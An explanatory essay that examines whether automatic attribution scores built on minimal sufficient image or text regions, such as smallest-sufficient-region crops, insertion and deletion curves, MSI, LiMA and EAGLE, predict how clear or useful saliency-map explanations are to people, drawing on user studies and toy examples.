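# Do attribution metrics based on minimal sufficient input predict how good an explanation is for human users?

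## What does it mean for a score to predict how good an explanation is for people?

An attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or small patch of an image or a word in a text, a weight for its influence on that output. Software usually draws the weights as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, in which the most influential parts stand out in colour. Researchers have invented many ways to compute attributions, and these can give conflicting results. Researchers have no correct heatmap to check against for a trained model, so they mostly compare methods with automatic scores.

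Some scores are based on minimal sufficient input. A heatmap scores well if it marks a small part of an image and little else, and the model gives the same answer when it receives only that part. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) has a score of this kind. It draws the smallest rectangle around the highest-weighted regions of an image, crops the image to it and measures the classifier's confidence on the crop. The paper uses the result "as a proxy for explanation quality". Explanations are usually meant for a human reader, but the calculation involves only a model and a heatmap.

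### Who uses attributions, and for what

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the attribution highlighted the snow. They computed the attribution with LIME, which greys out random patches of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes and fits a weighted sum to those changes. The patches with the largest weights become the explanation. For text, LIME drops words instead of patches. If a model labels "I like this movie" as positive, most of the weight would probably fall on "like".

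The husky experiment was about finding a bias. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, at first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. (The same people looked at the same pictures twice, so the second look may account for some of the change.)

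Other users want to predict what a model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked lay people to work out how a classifier told apart two families of leaves that can't be separated by shape alone, a real problem for palaeobotanists. Others want to catch a model's errors. A hospital might show a heatmap beside each finding on a chest X-ray, assuming that a reader will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria examine this assumption in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). Some users make decisions together with a model. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor learns that a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting in favour and the absence of fatigue counting against, and has to decide whether to accept the prediction.

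A heatmap that serves one of these purposes may be poor for another. An engineer looking for a bias can spend an afternoon on fifty heatmaps, while the doctor has only a few minutes for one patient.

### Four things people call quality

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how closely the explanation matches what people think the right evidence is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote that researchers often conflate the two. They argued that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation.

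*Usefulness* is how much an explanation measurably improves a person's performance on a stated task. Colin and colleagues express it as a ratio. They train one group of people on examples of a model's behaviour with explanations and another group without, then test how accurately each group predicts the model's output on new images. If the group without explanations gets 60% right and the group with them gets 75%, the usefulness is 75/60, or 1.25. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

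*Reported satisfaction* is what people say about an explanation when asked. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated heatmaps from 1 to 5 on two statements, one about trust and one that read "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision." A student could agree with the second statement without understanding the decision, and the rating would not show this.

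The husky picture shows that an explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. The heatmap on the snow is faithful because the snow did drive the output. It is implausible as evidence for a wolf, and someone hoping for reassurance might well rate it low, but it is exactly right for a person looking for a bias. If a faulty method had highlighted the dog's muzzle instead, most people would find the heatmap plausible and many would rate it highly, but it would hide the model's reliance on the snow.

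An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system whose heatmap highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust answers whose heatmaps highlight punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every heatmap misstates what the model relied on. An explanation's usefulness therefore doesn't establish its faithfulness, or vice versa.

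Real heatmaps raise the same difficulty. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that the informative parts of many pictures are also the visually striking ones, such as brain lesions that stand out against the surrounding tissue. A method that merely picks up whatever is striking would look convincing on such pictures. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible heatmaps tend to accompany correct answers. They used two chest X-ray classifiers and three hospital datasets, with 303,768 decisions per classifier, and measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the relevant region of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence never improved the detector by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. No radiologist read the heatmaps, so the test shows only how much one simple summary of a heatmap reveals about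 errors, and a skilled reader might extract more.

People can also be more satisfied with an explanation that is less useful to them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or photographs of similar meals. Most participants preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. But when the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. Neither kind of explanation was an attribution, so these figures do not apply to heatmaps, but people's preferences are probably an unreliable guide to usefulness there too.

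### Why score explanations without people?

An automatic score is cheap and fast, and the same code on the same data should return the same number. A developer can adjust a method, score it on thousands of images overnight and adjust it again in the morning. A user study needs recruitment, payment and often ethical approval. It also needs new participants for each version of the explanation, because people who have already learned how the model behaves would bring that knowledge to the next version.

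Testing explanations with people can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50, with lay people recruited online, though radiologists would cost a good deal more. Even so, few papers report such tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that had tested explanations with people. That percentage is probably too low, because the search looked for particular phrases in titles and abstracts, which don't always mention a paper's user study. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user evaluations in one paper out of five. By either count, most claims that people will understand an explanation have not been tested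 with people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real tasks and the people who do them, for instance doctors making diagnoses with and without the explanation.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict a model's output from an input and an explanation.
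- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for explanation quality, and researchers compute it.

Scores based on minimal sufficient input belong to functionally-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation in question. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They ask that the claim match the evaluation. A computer can check whether a method finds smaller regions that preserve the model's output, but the claim that the method gives clearer explanations needs either a user study or earlier evidence that the score correlates with clarity.

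Even results from a study with people may not apply to real work. When Buçinca and colleagues gave participants the simplified task of predicting the AI's answer, accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, and participants preferred the photographs. The difference in catching errors appeared only when people had to make the nutritional judgement themselves, and the preference then reversed. The results probably differed because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it.

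### What "predict" could mean

Researchers usually describe the link between a score and a human outcome with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two quantities rise together along a straight line, −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The coefficient does not depend on how steep the line is, so r can be high whether the benefit to users is large or tiny. Similar coefficients, such as Kendall's τ, apply the same scale to rankings.

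Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, used such correlations to question the assumption that systems with higher automatic scores on public leaderboards, where developers compete, are more useful to people. They tested this on HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system answers a question from Wikipedia passages and selects the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard score measures how well both the answer and the selected sentences overlap with those that human annotators chose. Seventy-five crowdworkers each rated the output of one of fifteen systems, ten real and five artificial, on points such as whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5.

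Schuff and colleagues also looked at successive twelve-month windows of submissions to the leaderboard. The correlation between leaderboard score and human ratings started out moderately positive and then declined, sometimes falling below zero. They interpreted this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The study included only ten real systems, so each window contains a handful and the trend is suggestive at best. The scores measured agreement with annotators, not minimal regions, and the human evaluation consisted mainly of ratings. The study does establish that the assumption behind the leaderboard can fail, and that a field can keep improving a score for years without discovering this.

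A score based on minimal sufficient input has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts how useful an explanation is for a given task and group of users. "Predict" can mean at least three things here.

A score might rank *methods* correctly, meaning the method with the best average score also helps people most. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposed a direct test, which ranks methods by how much they improve users' predictions of a model and compares that ranking with the one from the automatic metrics. The comparison has to hold the model and the kind of data fixed, because someone choosing a method has only one of each. The setting matters even when researchers only compare scores with each other. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) ranked four methods separately within each of 1,040 combinations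 of dataset, model and data split, and the pattern of agreement between its own score and established ones changed at that level.

A score might instead rank *single explanations* correctly, predicting which of two heatmaps will help a person more. A hospital that wanted to withhold bad heatmaps would need such a score. Ranking methods correctly isn't enough, because a score's averages can be in the right order even when its values for individual heatmaps are mostly noise. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability measures from psychological testing and found that scores could be inconsistent from one heatmap to the next. Conversely, a score could rank the heatmaps within each method correctly but compare the methods wrongly. For example, if one method draws smooth blobs and another draws scattered dots, the score might not account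 for people finding dots harder to read.

Finally, a score might predict the *size* of the benefit. Imagine three methods with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 whose users predict a model's output 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points better than people without explanations. The scores rank the methods perfectly and r is exactly 1, but the best method improves users' predictions by only 0.2 percentage points more than the worst. The benefit also may not grow evenly with the score. In a 200-person experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that people predicted a simulated classifier about equally badly whether the heatmap overlapped the true evidence by 70% or by 55%. A score that predicts size only roughly can also get the ranking wrong. If its predictions are accurate to within five percentage points, it cannot reliably order two methods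 whose benefits differ by two points.

A correlation found on one dataset may also fail to hold on another. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different output. On one dataset, several automatic metrics correlated with people's ratings at between −0.38 and −0.64, but no metric was a reliable substitute for human judgement across all the datasets. Attributions are a different kind of explanation, but a correlation found for them on one dataset is likewise evidence only about that dataset until someone repeats the test on another.

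## How do minimal-region scores work?

A minimal-region score is any automatic score that improves when a small part of the input, selected using a heatmap, is enough to keep, destroy or correct a model's output. A heatmap can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how this can happen.

### A model that recognises birds

Suppose a model outputs "bird" if a picture contains either a beak and an eye or a wing and a tail, and a particular picture contains all four parts.

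A *sufficient region* is a part of the input that keeps the original output when the model receives nothing else. The beak, eye and wing together are sufficient, but the wing adds nothing. A sufficient region is *minimal* if it stops being sufficient as soon as it loses any piece. This picture has two:

- beak and eye
- wing and tail

A *necessary region* is a part of the input whose removal destroys the original output. Removing the beak is not enough, because the wing and tail remain. Both pairs have to be broken, and there are four ways to do that without removing more than necessary:

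- beak and wing
- beak and tail
- eye and wing
- eye and tail

The lists have no entries in common. The model still outputs "bird" without the beak and eye, but not when it receives only the beak and wing.

Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, use a formula of the same form to argue that there may be no single necessary or sufficient part. This is a problem for heatmaps, which give each part one weight and so cannot show that the beak counts only together with the eye.

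A picture can have several minimal sufficient regions of different sizes. Say the beak covers 2% of the picture, the eye 1%, the wing 15% and the tail 7%. The beak and eye together cover 3%, and the wing and tail cover 22%. Both pairs are minimal sufficient regions, but only the beak and eye are the *smallest* one. A heatmap on the wing and tail would be just as faithful to the model but would score about seven times worse on area. The smallest necessary region is the eye and tail, at 8%. It is larger than the smallest sufficient region because the model can use either pair, so destroying its output requires removing part of each. If the model accepted only the beak and eye, the smallest necessary region would be the eye alone, at 1%, which is smaller than the 3% needed for sufficiency.

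### Scoring a crop by its size and the model's confidence

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) applied this distinction to image classifiers in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They defined the *smallest sufficient region* as the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and the *smallest destroying region* as the smallest one whose removal prevents it. The smallest destroying region is the smallest necessary region in the terms used above.

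Dabkowski and Gal illustrate both regions with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region is a small piece of one seal, including parts of the face with whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident that it shows a seal. They say that even a human would struggle to recognise what is in it. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals in the picture.

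They then turned the smallest sufficient region into a score for heatmaps:

1. Draw the tightest rectangle that contains everything the heatmap marks.
2. Crop the picture to that rectangle and stretch the crop to the size the classifier expects.
3. Record *a*, the crop's share of the original area, and *p*, the classifier's confidence in the original class when it receives the crop.
4. Compute s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p).

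Lower values are better. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score stable for very small crops.

With natural logarithms, a crop that covers a quarter of the picture and gets a confidence of 0.9 scores s = log(0.25) − log(0.9) = −1.28. A second crop that covers a tenth of the picture and gets a confidence of 0.5 scores log(0.10) − log(0.5) = −1.61. The second score is lower, and therefore better, even though the model's confidence has nearly halved.

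Because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, the score ranks crops by area divided by confidence. Halving both the area and the confidence therefore leaves the score unchanged, until the crop reaches the floor. A crop of 5% with a confidence of 0.2 scores −1.39, which is still better than the first crop's score. At a confidence of 0.2, the classifier may well give another class a higher confidence, so a heatmap can get the better score for a crop that the model misclassifies.

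The score also depends on the rectangular crop, which may contain evidence that the heatmap left out. If a heatmap for the toy bird marked only the eye and the tail, at opposite ends of the animal, the tightest rectangle around them would probably include the wing too. The model would then output "bird", even though the marked parts alone would not be sufficient. Dabkowski and Gal had a good reason to crop, since a finely patterned mask can itself fool a classifier.

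They tested the score on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Their own heatmaps came from a second neural network that they had trained to draw small, smooth masks. Its training favoured masks that kept the classifier's confidence high when shown and brought it down when removed. The average scores were:

| What determines the crop | Average score (lower is better) |
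|---|---|
| Nothing: the whole picture | 1.366 |
| A centred box covering half the picture | 0.645 |
| A heatmap from the classifier's gradients | 0.451 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained masks | 0.318 |
| Boxes that people drew around the object | 0.284 |

The centred box is the same for every picture and contains no information about the classifier, but it improves on the whole picture's score by about two thirds as much as the trained masks do. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the area term, since halving the area lowers the score by 0.69 and the classifier's confidence hardly changes. Because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, a good score on such pictures is only partly evidence that a method reveals anything about the model.

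### Searching for a region that meets a threshold

The logarithmic score lets a small area compensate for lost confidence. Another approach sets the confidence a region must reach, then compares regions only by size. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) define a *minimal sufficient explanation* as a region that gets at least 90% of the classifier's confidence on the full picture, and would fall below that threshold if any piece were removed. If the full picture gets 0.95, a region needs about 0.86. The first of the two crops above would reach that threshold, and the second would not.

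Shitole and colleagues divided each picture into a grid of 49 patches and filled the hidden patches with black or a heavy blur. Trying every combination of patches would take too long, so they used a beam search, which keeps a few promising regions and adds one patch at a time to each until a region is sufficient. Fewer patches mean a more compact explanation. With VGG, an image classifier from 2014, 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures had a minimal sufficient explanation of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture. When they instead took patches in the order given by two established heatmap methods, ten patches were enough for only about 50% of the pictures.

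Real pictures can have several minimal sufficient regions, as the toy bird does. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per picture if the regions may not share a patch, and about five if they may share one. The first average is hard to reconcile with another count in the same paper, in which 79% of pictures have only one region when no sharing is allowed, even with the widest search. Under either figure, some pictures have more than one region, and a method that returns a single region leaves the others out.

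*Extremal Perturbation* searches for masks of any smooth shape instead of combinations of patches. An earlier method had looked for one mask that balanced the model's response against the mask's size and smoothness. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that these quantities have no common unit, so nobody could tell what a given balance meant. They fixed the size instead:

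1. Choose an area, for instance 10% of the picture.
2. Among smooth masks of exactly that area, find the one that gives the highest model response when everything outside it is blurred. The search starts from a mask that keeps the whole picture and adjusts it over 1,600 small steps.
3. Repeat for other areas.
4. Report the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen response, usually the response to the full picture.

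If Φ is the model's response and m(a) is the best mask of area a, the reported area is the smallest a for which Φ(picture seen through m(a)) ≥ Φ₀, the chosen threshold. A smaller value means that less of the picture is enough to reach the threshold. Part of a picture can produce the full response because other parts can count against the answer. In one example, a mask covering about 15% of the picture got a higher response than the whole picture did.

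In their experiments, Fong and colleagues searched for masks at six areas between 5% and 80%, so a reported 20% means only that the search succeeded at 20% and failed at 10%. They conclude that no smaller mask can do as well, but the search may miss the best mask, and it did not try every area.

The same procedure can look for necessary regions. The *deletion* version blurs the region inside the mask and searches for the mask that gives the lowest response. A hybrid version maximises the response to the region inside the mask minus the response to the region outside it. Papers that use Extremal Perturbation, including those that later tested it on people, therefore need to specify which version they used.

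### Deletion and insertion curves

All the approaches so far pick out one region. Most heatmaps give continuous weights with no obvious cutoff, so researchers more often score the whole ranking. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two scores that have since become standard.

For the *deletion score*, a program removes pixels in order of their weight in the heatmap, highest first, and records the model's confidence in the original class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed. If the heatmap gives the most weight to the pixels the model depends on, confidence drops early and the area is small, so lower is better. For the *insertion score*, the program starts from an image without detail and adds pixels in the same order. Confidence should rise early, so higher is better. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

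Petsiuk and colleagues filled deleted pixels with a constant colour but began insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the picture, because a shape revealed on a plain background can mislead the classifier. For example, it might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. The choice of filling can also affect what the scores measure.

The two scores can disagree, as the toy bird shows. Suppose each part counts as one step, and confidence is 1 when the model outputs "bird" and 0 otherwise. One heatmap ranks the parts beak, eye, wing, tail. The model outputs "bird" after two parts are inserted, but it takes three deletions to stop it, because the wing and tail are enough without the beak and eye. Both areas under the curves are 0.625. A second heatmap ranks the parts beak, wing, eye, tail. With this ranking, insertion takes three parts and deletion takes two, and both areas are 0.375. The first heatmap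 therefore has the better insertion score, and the second has the better deletion score.

No ranking here can get both the best insertion score, which requires the top two parts to come from the same pair, and the best deletion score, which requires them to come from different pairs. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, with real classifiers, some attribution methods ranked necessary pixels well and others ranked sufficient pixels well, but none was always best at both.

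*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper heatmaps tend to get better deletion scores, while more spread-out heatmaps tend to get better insertion scores. Insertion starts from an image very unlike a natural picture, so secondary details around the object help the model, and a spread-out heatmap adds them sooner.

Even where compactness improves the insertion score, the effect is modest. If confidence climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the first 10% of pixels and stays there, the score is 0.855. If the climb takes 20% of the pixels, the score is 0.81, so doubling the size of the sufficient region lowers the score by less than 0.05.

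Comparing scores between papers is also risky. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most researchers follow the curve through every pixel, but some stop at 50%, 30% or 3.6% of the pixels.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text

For text, the usual equivalents come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that back up their outputs with snippets of the input, which it calls rationales. Its two scores compare the model's confidence in its original answer before and after a change to the text:

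- Sufficiency = confidence in the full text − confidence in the snippet alone. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = confidence in the full text − confidence in the text without the snippet. Higher is better.

Suppose a model labels the sentence "I like this movie" positive with a confidence of 0.95. If its confidence is 0.90 when given only "like", the sufficiency of "like" is 0.05, which is good. If its confidence is 0.55 when given "I this movie", the comprehensiveness of "like" is 0.40. The term "sufficiency" can be confusing because a high value means that the snippet is insufficient.

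Neither the sufficiency formula nor the comprehensiveness formula includes length. A snippet that is the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness is usually high because removing it leaves no text. They become minimal-region scores only when someone also limits the snippet's length, for example by comparing methods on their top 10% of words.

### A 2026 score that subtracts the marked area

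Deletion and insertion curves also don't measure how much of the picture the heatmap colours strongly. They remove or add pixels by rank, so they depend only on the order of the pixels. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) show two heatmaps for the same picture of a digit, one of which marks far more than the digit. Both get an insertion score of 0.889 and a deletion score of 0.164.

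Their alternative is the Minimality-Sufficiency Integration score, or MSI. It begins by choosing a cut-off between 0 and 1 and treating every pixel with a weight above it as marked. The calculation then has three parts:

- *Separation* is the model's accuracy on the marked pixels alone minus its accuracy on the unmarked pixels alone.
- *Ranking* is the average accuracy as the cut-off rises and fewer marked pixels remain visible, minus the average accuracy as the program deletes marked pixels from the top down, with the unmarked ones already hidden.
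- *Mask penalty* is the share of the picture that the heatmap marks.

MSI = ½ × (separation + ranking) − mask penalty

Higher scores are better. The theoretical range is −2 to 1, though Singh and colleagues expect practical values between −1 and 1. The first half of the formula gives almost the same result for the two digit heatmaps, 0.864 and 0.868. The mask penalty is 0.247 for the compact heatmap and 0.887 for the other, so their final scores are 0.617 and −0.019.

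MSI therefore takes size into account, but it doesn't simply favour the smallest sufficient region, as the toy bird example shows. Suppose a heatmap gives a weight of 1 to the parts it marks and 0 to everything else. The text formulas also work for pictures, so the table includes them for comparison.

| Marked parts | Area | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | MSI (higher is better) |
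|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and eye | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Eye and tail | 8% | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| All four | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The beak and eye are the smallest sufficient region, but marking all four parts gives a much higher MSI. When only the beak and eye are marked, the model still recognises the bird from the unmarked wing and tail, so separation is 0. MSI favours a heatmap that marks all the evidence and nothing else, while Dabkowski and Gal's score would favour one that marks only the beak and eye.

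Singh and colleagues note that a score near 0 can mean either that the heatmap marks too much or that it marks a good minimal region but the picture contains another. They recommend looking at the pictures to find out which. They also suggest searching for the cut-off that maximises the final score for a given model and dataset.

They also trained a small network, LAX, to draw heatmaps that do well on an approximation of the score. With a standard classifier, LAX had the highest MSI on all three of their datasets. On the digits, for instance, it scored 0.582, while the best of the five other methods scored 0.128. LAX was expected to do well on MSI because its training targeted that score. Its results varied on scores it was not trained for. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, LAX had a better insertion score than Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method (0.739 against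 0.637), but a worse deletion score (0.581 against 0.384).

### LiMA: choosing regions one at a time

Other recent work builds the search for small regions into the attribution method. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, present LiMA, short for "Less input is More faithful for Attribution". It cuts a picture into about 49 pieces and puts them in order of importance. To choose the next piece, it tries each candidate together with the pieces already chosen and adds up four quantities:

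- *Consistency* measures how closely the model's internal representation of the chosen pieces matches the target class. Its weight is 20.
- *Collaboration* measures how poorly the rest of the picture matches the target class. Its weight is 5.
- *Confidence* is high when the model's output concentrates on few classes. Its weight is 0.05.
- *Effectiveness* is high when the chosen pieces differ from one another. Its weight is 0.01.

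The weights make two terms dominate the score: consistency, which tests whether a region is sufficient, and collaboration, which tests whether it is necessary. To save time, LiMA fills the ranking from both ends. After adding the best piece to the front, it chooses one of the eight weakest candidates to put at the back.

LiMA reached an insertion score of 0.744 and a deletion score of 0.093 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, had classified correctly. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method, scored 0.535 and 0.162. LiMA took about nine seconds per picture, compared with about two for RISE.

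A smaller test on 100 pictures shows that a search on a real model can get better at finding one kind of region while getting worse at finding the other. When Chen and colleagues switched off consistency, which left LiMA's search guided mainly by necessity, its deletion score on CLIP improved from 0.120 to 0.098, but its insertion score fell from 0.798 to 0.625.

The size of the region LiMA finds also depends on how the program first divides the picture. Chen and colleagues compared SLICO, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, with Segment Anything, which tries to outline whole objects and their parts, keeping the rest of the method the same. For a picture of a marmot, the region at which LiMA stopped covered 12.4% of the picture with SLICO and 63.4% with Segment Anything. For a toaster, it covered 96.0% with SLICO and 5.5% with Segment Anything. They chose these pictures to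 show how each tool can fail, so the results don't show how often it does. But size alone is a poor description of what a model needs, because the region can change this much while the model stays the same.

LiMA also has a score for pictures that the model gets wrong. The program reveals up to a set share of each picture and records the model's highest confidence in the correct class along the way. The *average highest confidence* is the mean of these values over many pictures, and higher is better. With up to a quarter of each picture visible, LiMA reached 0.644 on CLIP's errors and RISE reached 0.271. The score still measures a form of sufficiency, because the model sees only the chosen pieces, but they now have to support the correct answer instead of the model's original one.

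### EAGLE: how much to remove to correct an error

EAGLE, introduced in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar search to multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. It scores each candidate region by adding two quantities. The *insight score* is the probability of the chosen words of the answer when the model is shown only that region. The *necessity score* is 1 minus their probability when the model is shown the rest of the picture. If several words are chosen, the program adds up the results. Chen, Guo and colleagues tested EAGLE on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, small open models that were already behind the leading systems of 2025.

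Part of the work concerns hallucinations, here meaning wrong answers to questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" If a model wrongly answers "Yes", EAGLE computes a heatmap for the answer "No" and uses it to find regions that stand in the way of the correct answer. A program removes these regions one after another until the model's answer changes. Two scores summarise the results:

- *Average Minimal Correction Region* is the average share of the regions that has to go before the answer is right. Lower is better.
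- *Correction Success Rate at 10%* is the percentage of errors that the program corrects by removing no more than 10% of the regions. Higher is better.

In the paper's comparisons on three models, EAGLE beat the strongest rival method by 73% to 83% on the first score and roughly doubled the rival's result on the second.

The first score measures how little of an input must be removed to correct an error. This makes it related to the smallest destroying region, although "minimal" in the score's name invites confusion with minimal sufficient regions. Suppose the toy bird model is given a picture of an aeroplane. The aeroplane has a wing and a tail, so the model outputs "bird". Removing the tail corrects the error, and the minimal correction region is the tail alone. But the tail alone is not sufficient for the output "bird", which also requires the wing, and it provides no evidence that the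 object is an aeroplane. A method could therefore do very well on the correction score and still be poor at finding what a model needs to answer correctly.

A correction may also come from the removal itself. Qwen2.5-VL wrongly answered that a picture did not contain a truck. After the program blacked out part of the picture, the model correctly answered "Yes", but described the truck as partly hidden by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". The model was now responding partly to the patch.

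### What these papers infer about clarity

Petsiuk and colleagues used deletion and insertion to test whether an explanation identifies what caused a model's output, not whether it is clear, and argued that it was better to keep people out of the evaluation. In their example, a classifier recognises cars partly by the road. This raises the same problem as the husky in the snow, because a correct heatmap would highlight some of the road and so score lower against boxes that people had drawn around the car.

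Dabkowski and Gal introduced their score to assess the "quality and interpretability" of heatmaps. Their masks scored almost as well as human-drawn boxes (0.318 for the masks and 0.284 for the boxes), so they concluded that the two were similarly interpretable. They did not test this with users, and the conclusion is in some tension with their own remark about the seal.

The recent papers make similar claims and didn't test users either. Singh and colleagues write that MSI "aligns better with human intuitions of explanation quality" than existing scores do. They support this with example pictures that they judged themselves. The EAGLE paper describes its heatmaps as "concise and human-consistent". It compares them with outlines that people had drawn around objects, and EAGLE's highest-weighted point fell inside the right outline more often than other methods' did. That is evidence of plausibility,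 but nobody had to use the heatmaps for a task.

The LiMA paper states that explanations should be evaluated "not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics", but it also calls LiMA's heatmaps "more interpretable and clearer" than those of other methods. In one of its examples, a photograph of a clownfish, a rival method seemed to locate the fish better, but the model did not respond as the program revealed the highlighted parts. LiMA's heatmap covered the fish and some of the background, and the model recognised the class. Chen and colleagues reasonably take this as a warning against judging faithfulness by eye. But a person comparing the two heatmaps might well find the rival's clearer, so the example is also a reason not to judge clarity by the score.

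## Why expect a smaller sufficient region to make a clearer explanation?

A good minimal-region score supports a claim of clarity only if four premises hold:

1. The region is what the model relied on.
2. A person can see what the region shows.
3. Less material is easier to take in, and the smaller region leaves out nothing that matters.
4. What a person learns from the region carries over to new inputs.

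The argument depends on all four. People learn nothing from a tiny region that nobody can recognise, and a recognisable region is of little use if what they learn from it applies only to that picture.

### What the score measures

A minimal-region score directly measures the model's response to a region. This is evidence for premise 1, but it isn't conclusive, because the toy bird picture has two minimal sufficient regions. The region's size addresses only the "less material" half of premise 3. Whether the smaller region has lost anything important depends on what the person wants to know, which the score doesn't take into account.

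Premise 2 is not part of it either. Two crops might each cover 5% of a picture and get a confidence of 0.9, even though one shows the whole face of a distant seal and the other shows a patch of whiskers. Dabkowski and Gal's score is −2.89 for both because it uses only area and confidence. Crops with better scores might still be easier to recognise, but only an experiment with people could show that.

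For premise 4, we can compare the toy bird model with a simpler one that outputs "bird" only when it finds a beak and an eye. On the picture with all four parts, both models have the same smallest sufficient region, and it gets the same score. But if a bird's head is behind a branch, the first model still outputs "bird" and the simpler one doesn't. Someone who has seen only a highlighted beak and eye can't know which output to expect. A deletion test would distinguish the models, but the person sees the heatmap and not the test result. Averaging the score over thousands of pictures doesn't help, because each value still describes a model's response to parts of a single picture.

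### The case for showing less

Premise 3 has the most research behind it. People have limited working memory, which a classic 1956 estimate put at about seven items. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites this estimate as a reason to expect some limit on the size of a usable explanation. It adds that an item can be a meaningful group, so the nine-letter string "CIAFBINSA" is only three items to someone who sees CIA, FBI and NSA in it.

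People also leave most causes out when they explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on this from philosophy and psychology. A short story about a fatal car accident, used in experiments, contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, yet people asked to explain the accident pick out only a few. People also tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes. In another experiment, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising and had two separate illnesses. In a follow-up on similar medical cases, this preference weakened when people had figures showing that the combination was more likely, but many still chose the single cause.

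This supports short explanations better than it supports minimal sufficient regions. The pregnancy explanation is simple because one cause accounts for three symptoms, whereas shrinking a region doesn't make it account for anything more. People also choose causes by criteria other than size. According to Miller, they look for what differs between the event and some alternative they have in mind, and they favour abnormal causes. That is why faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, although both were necessary.

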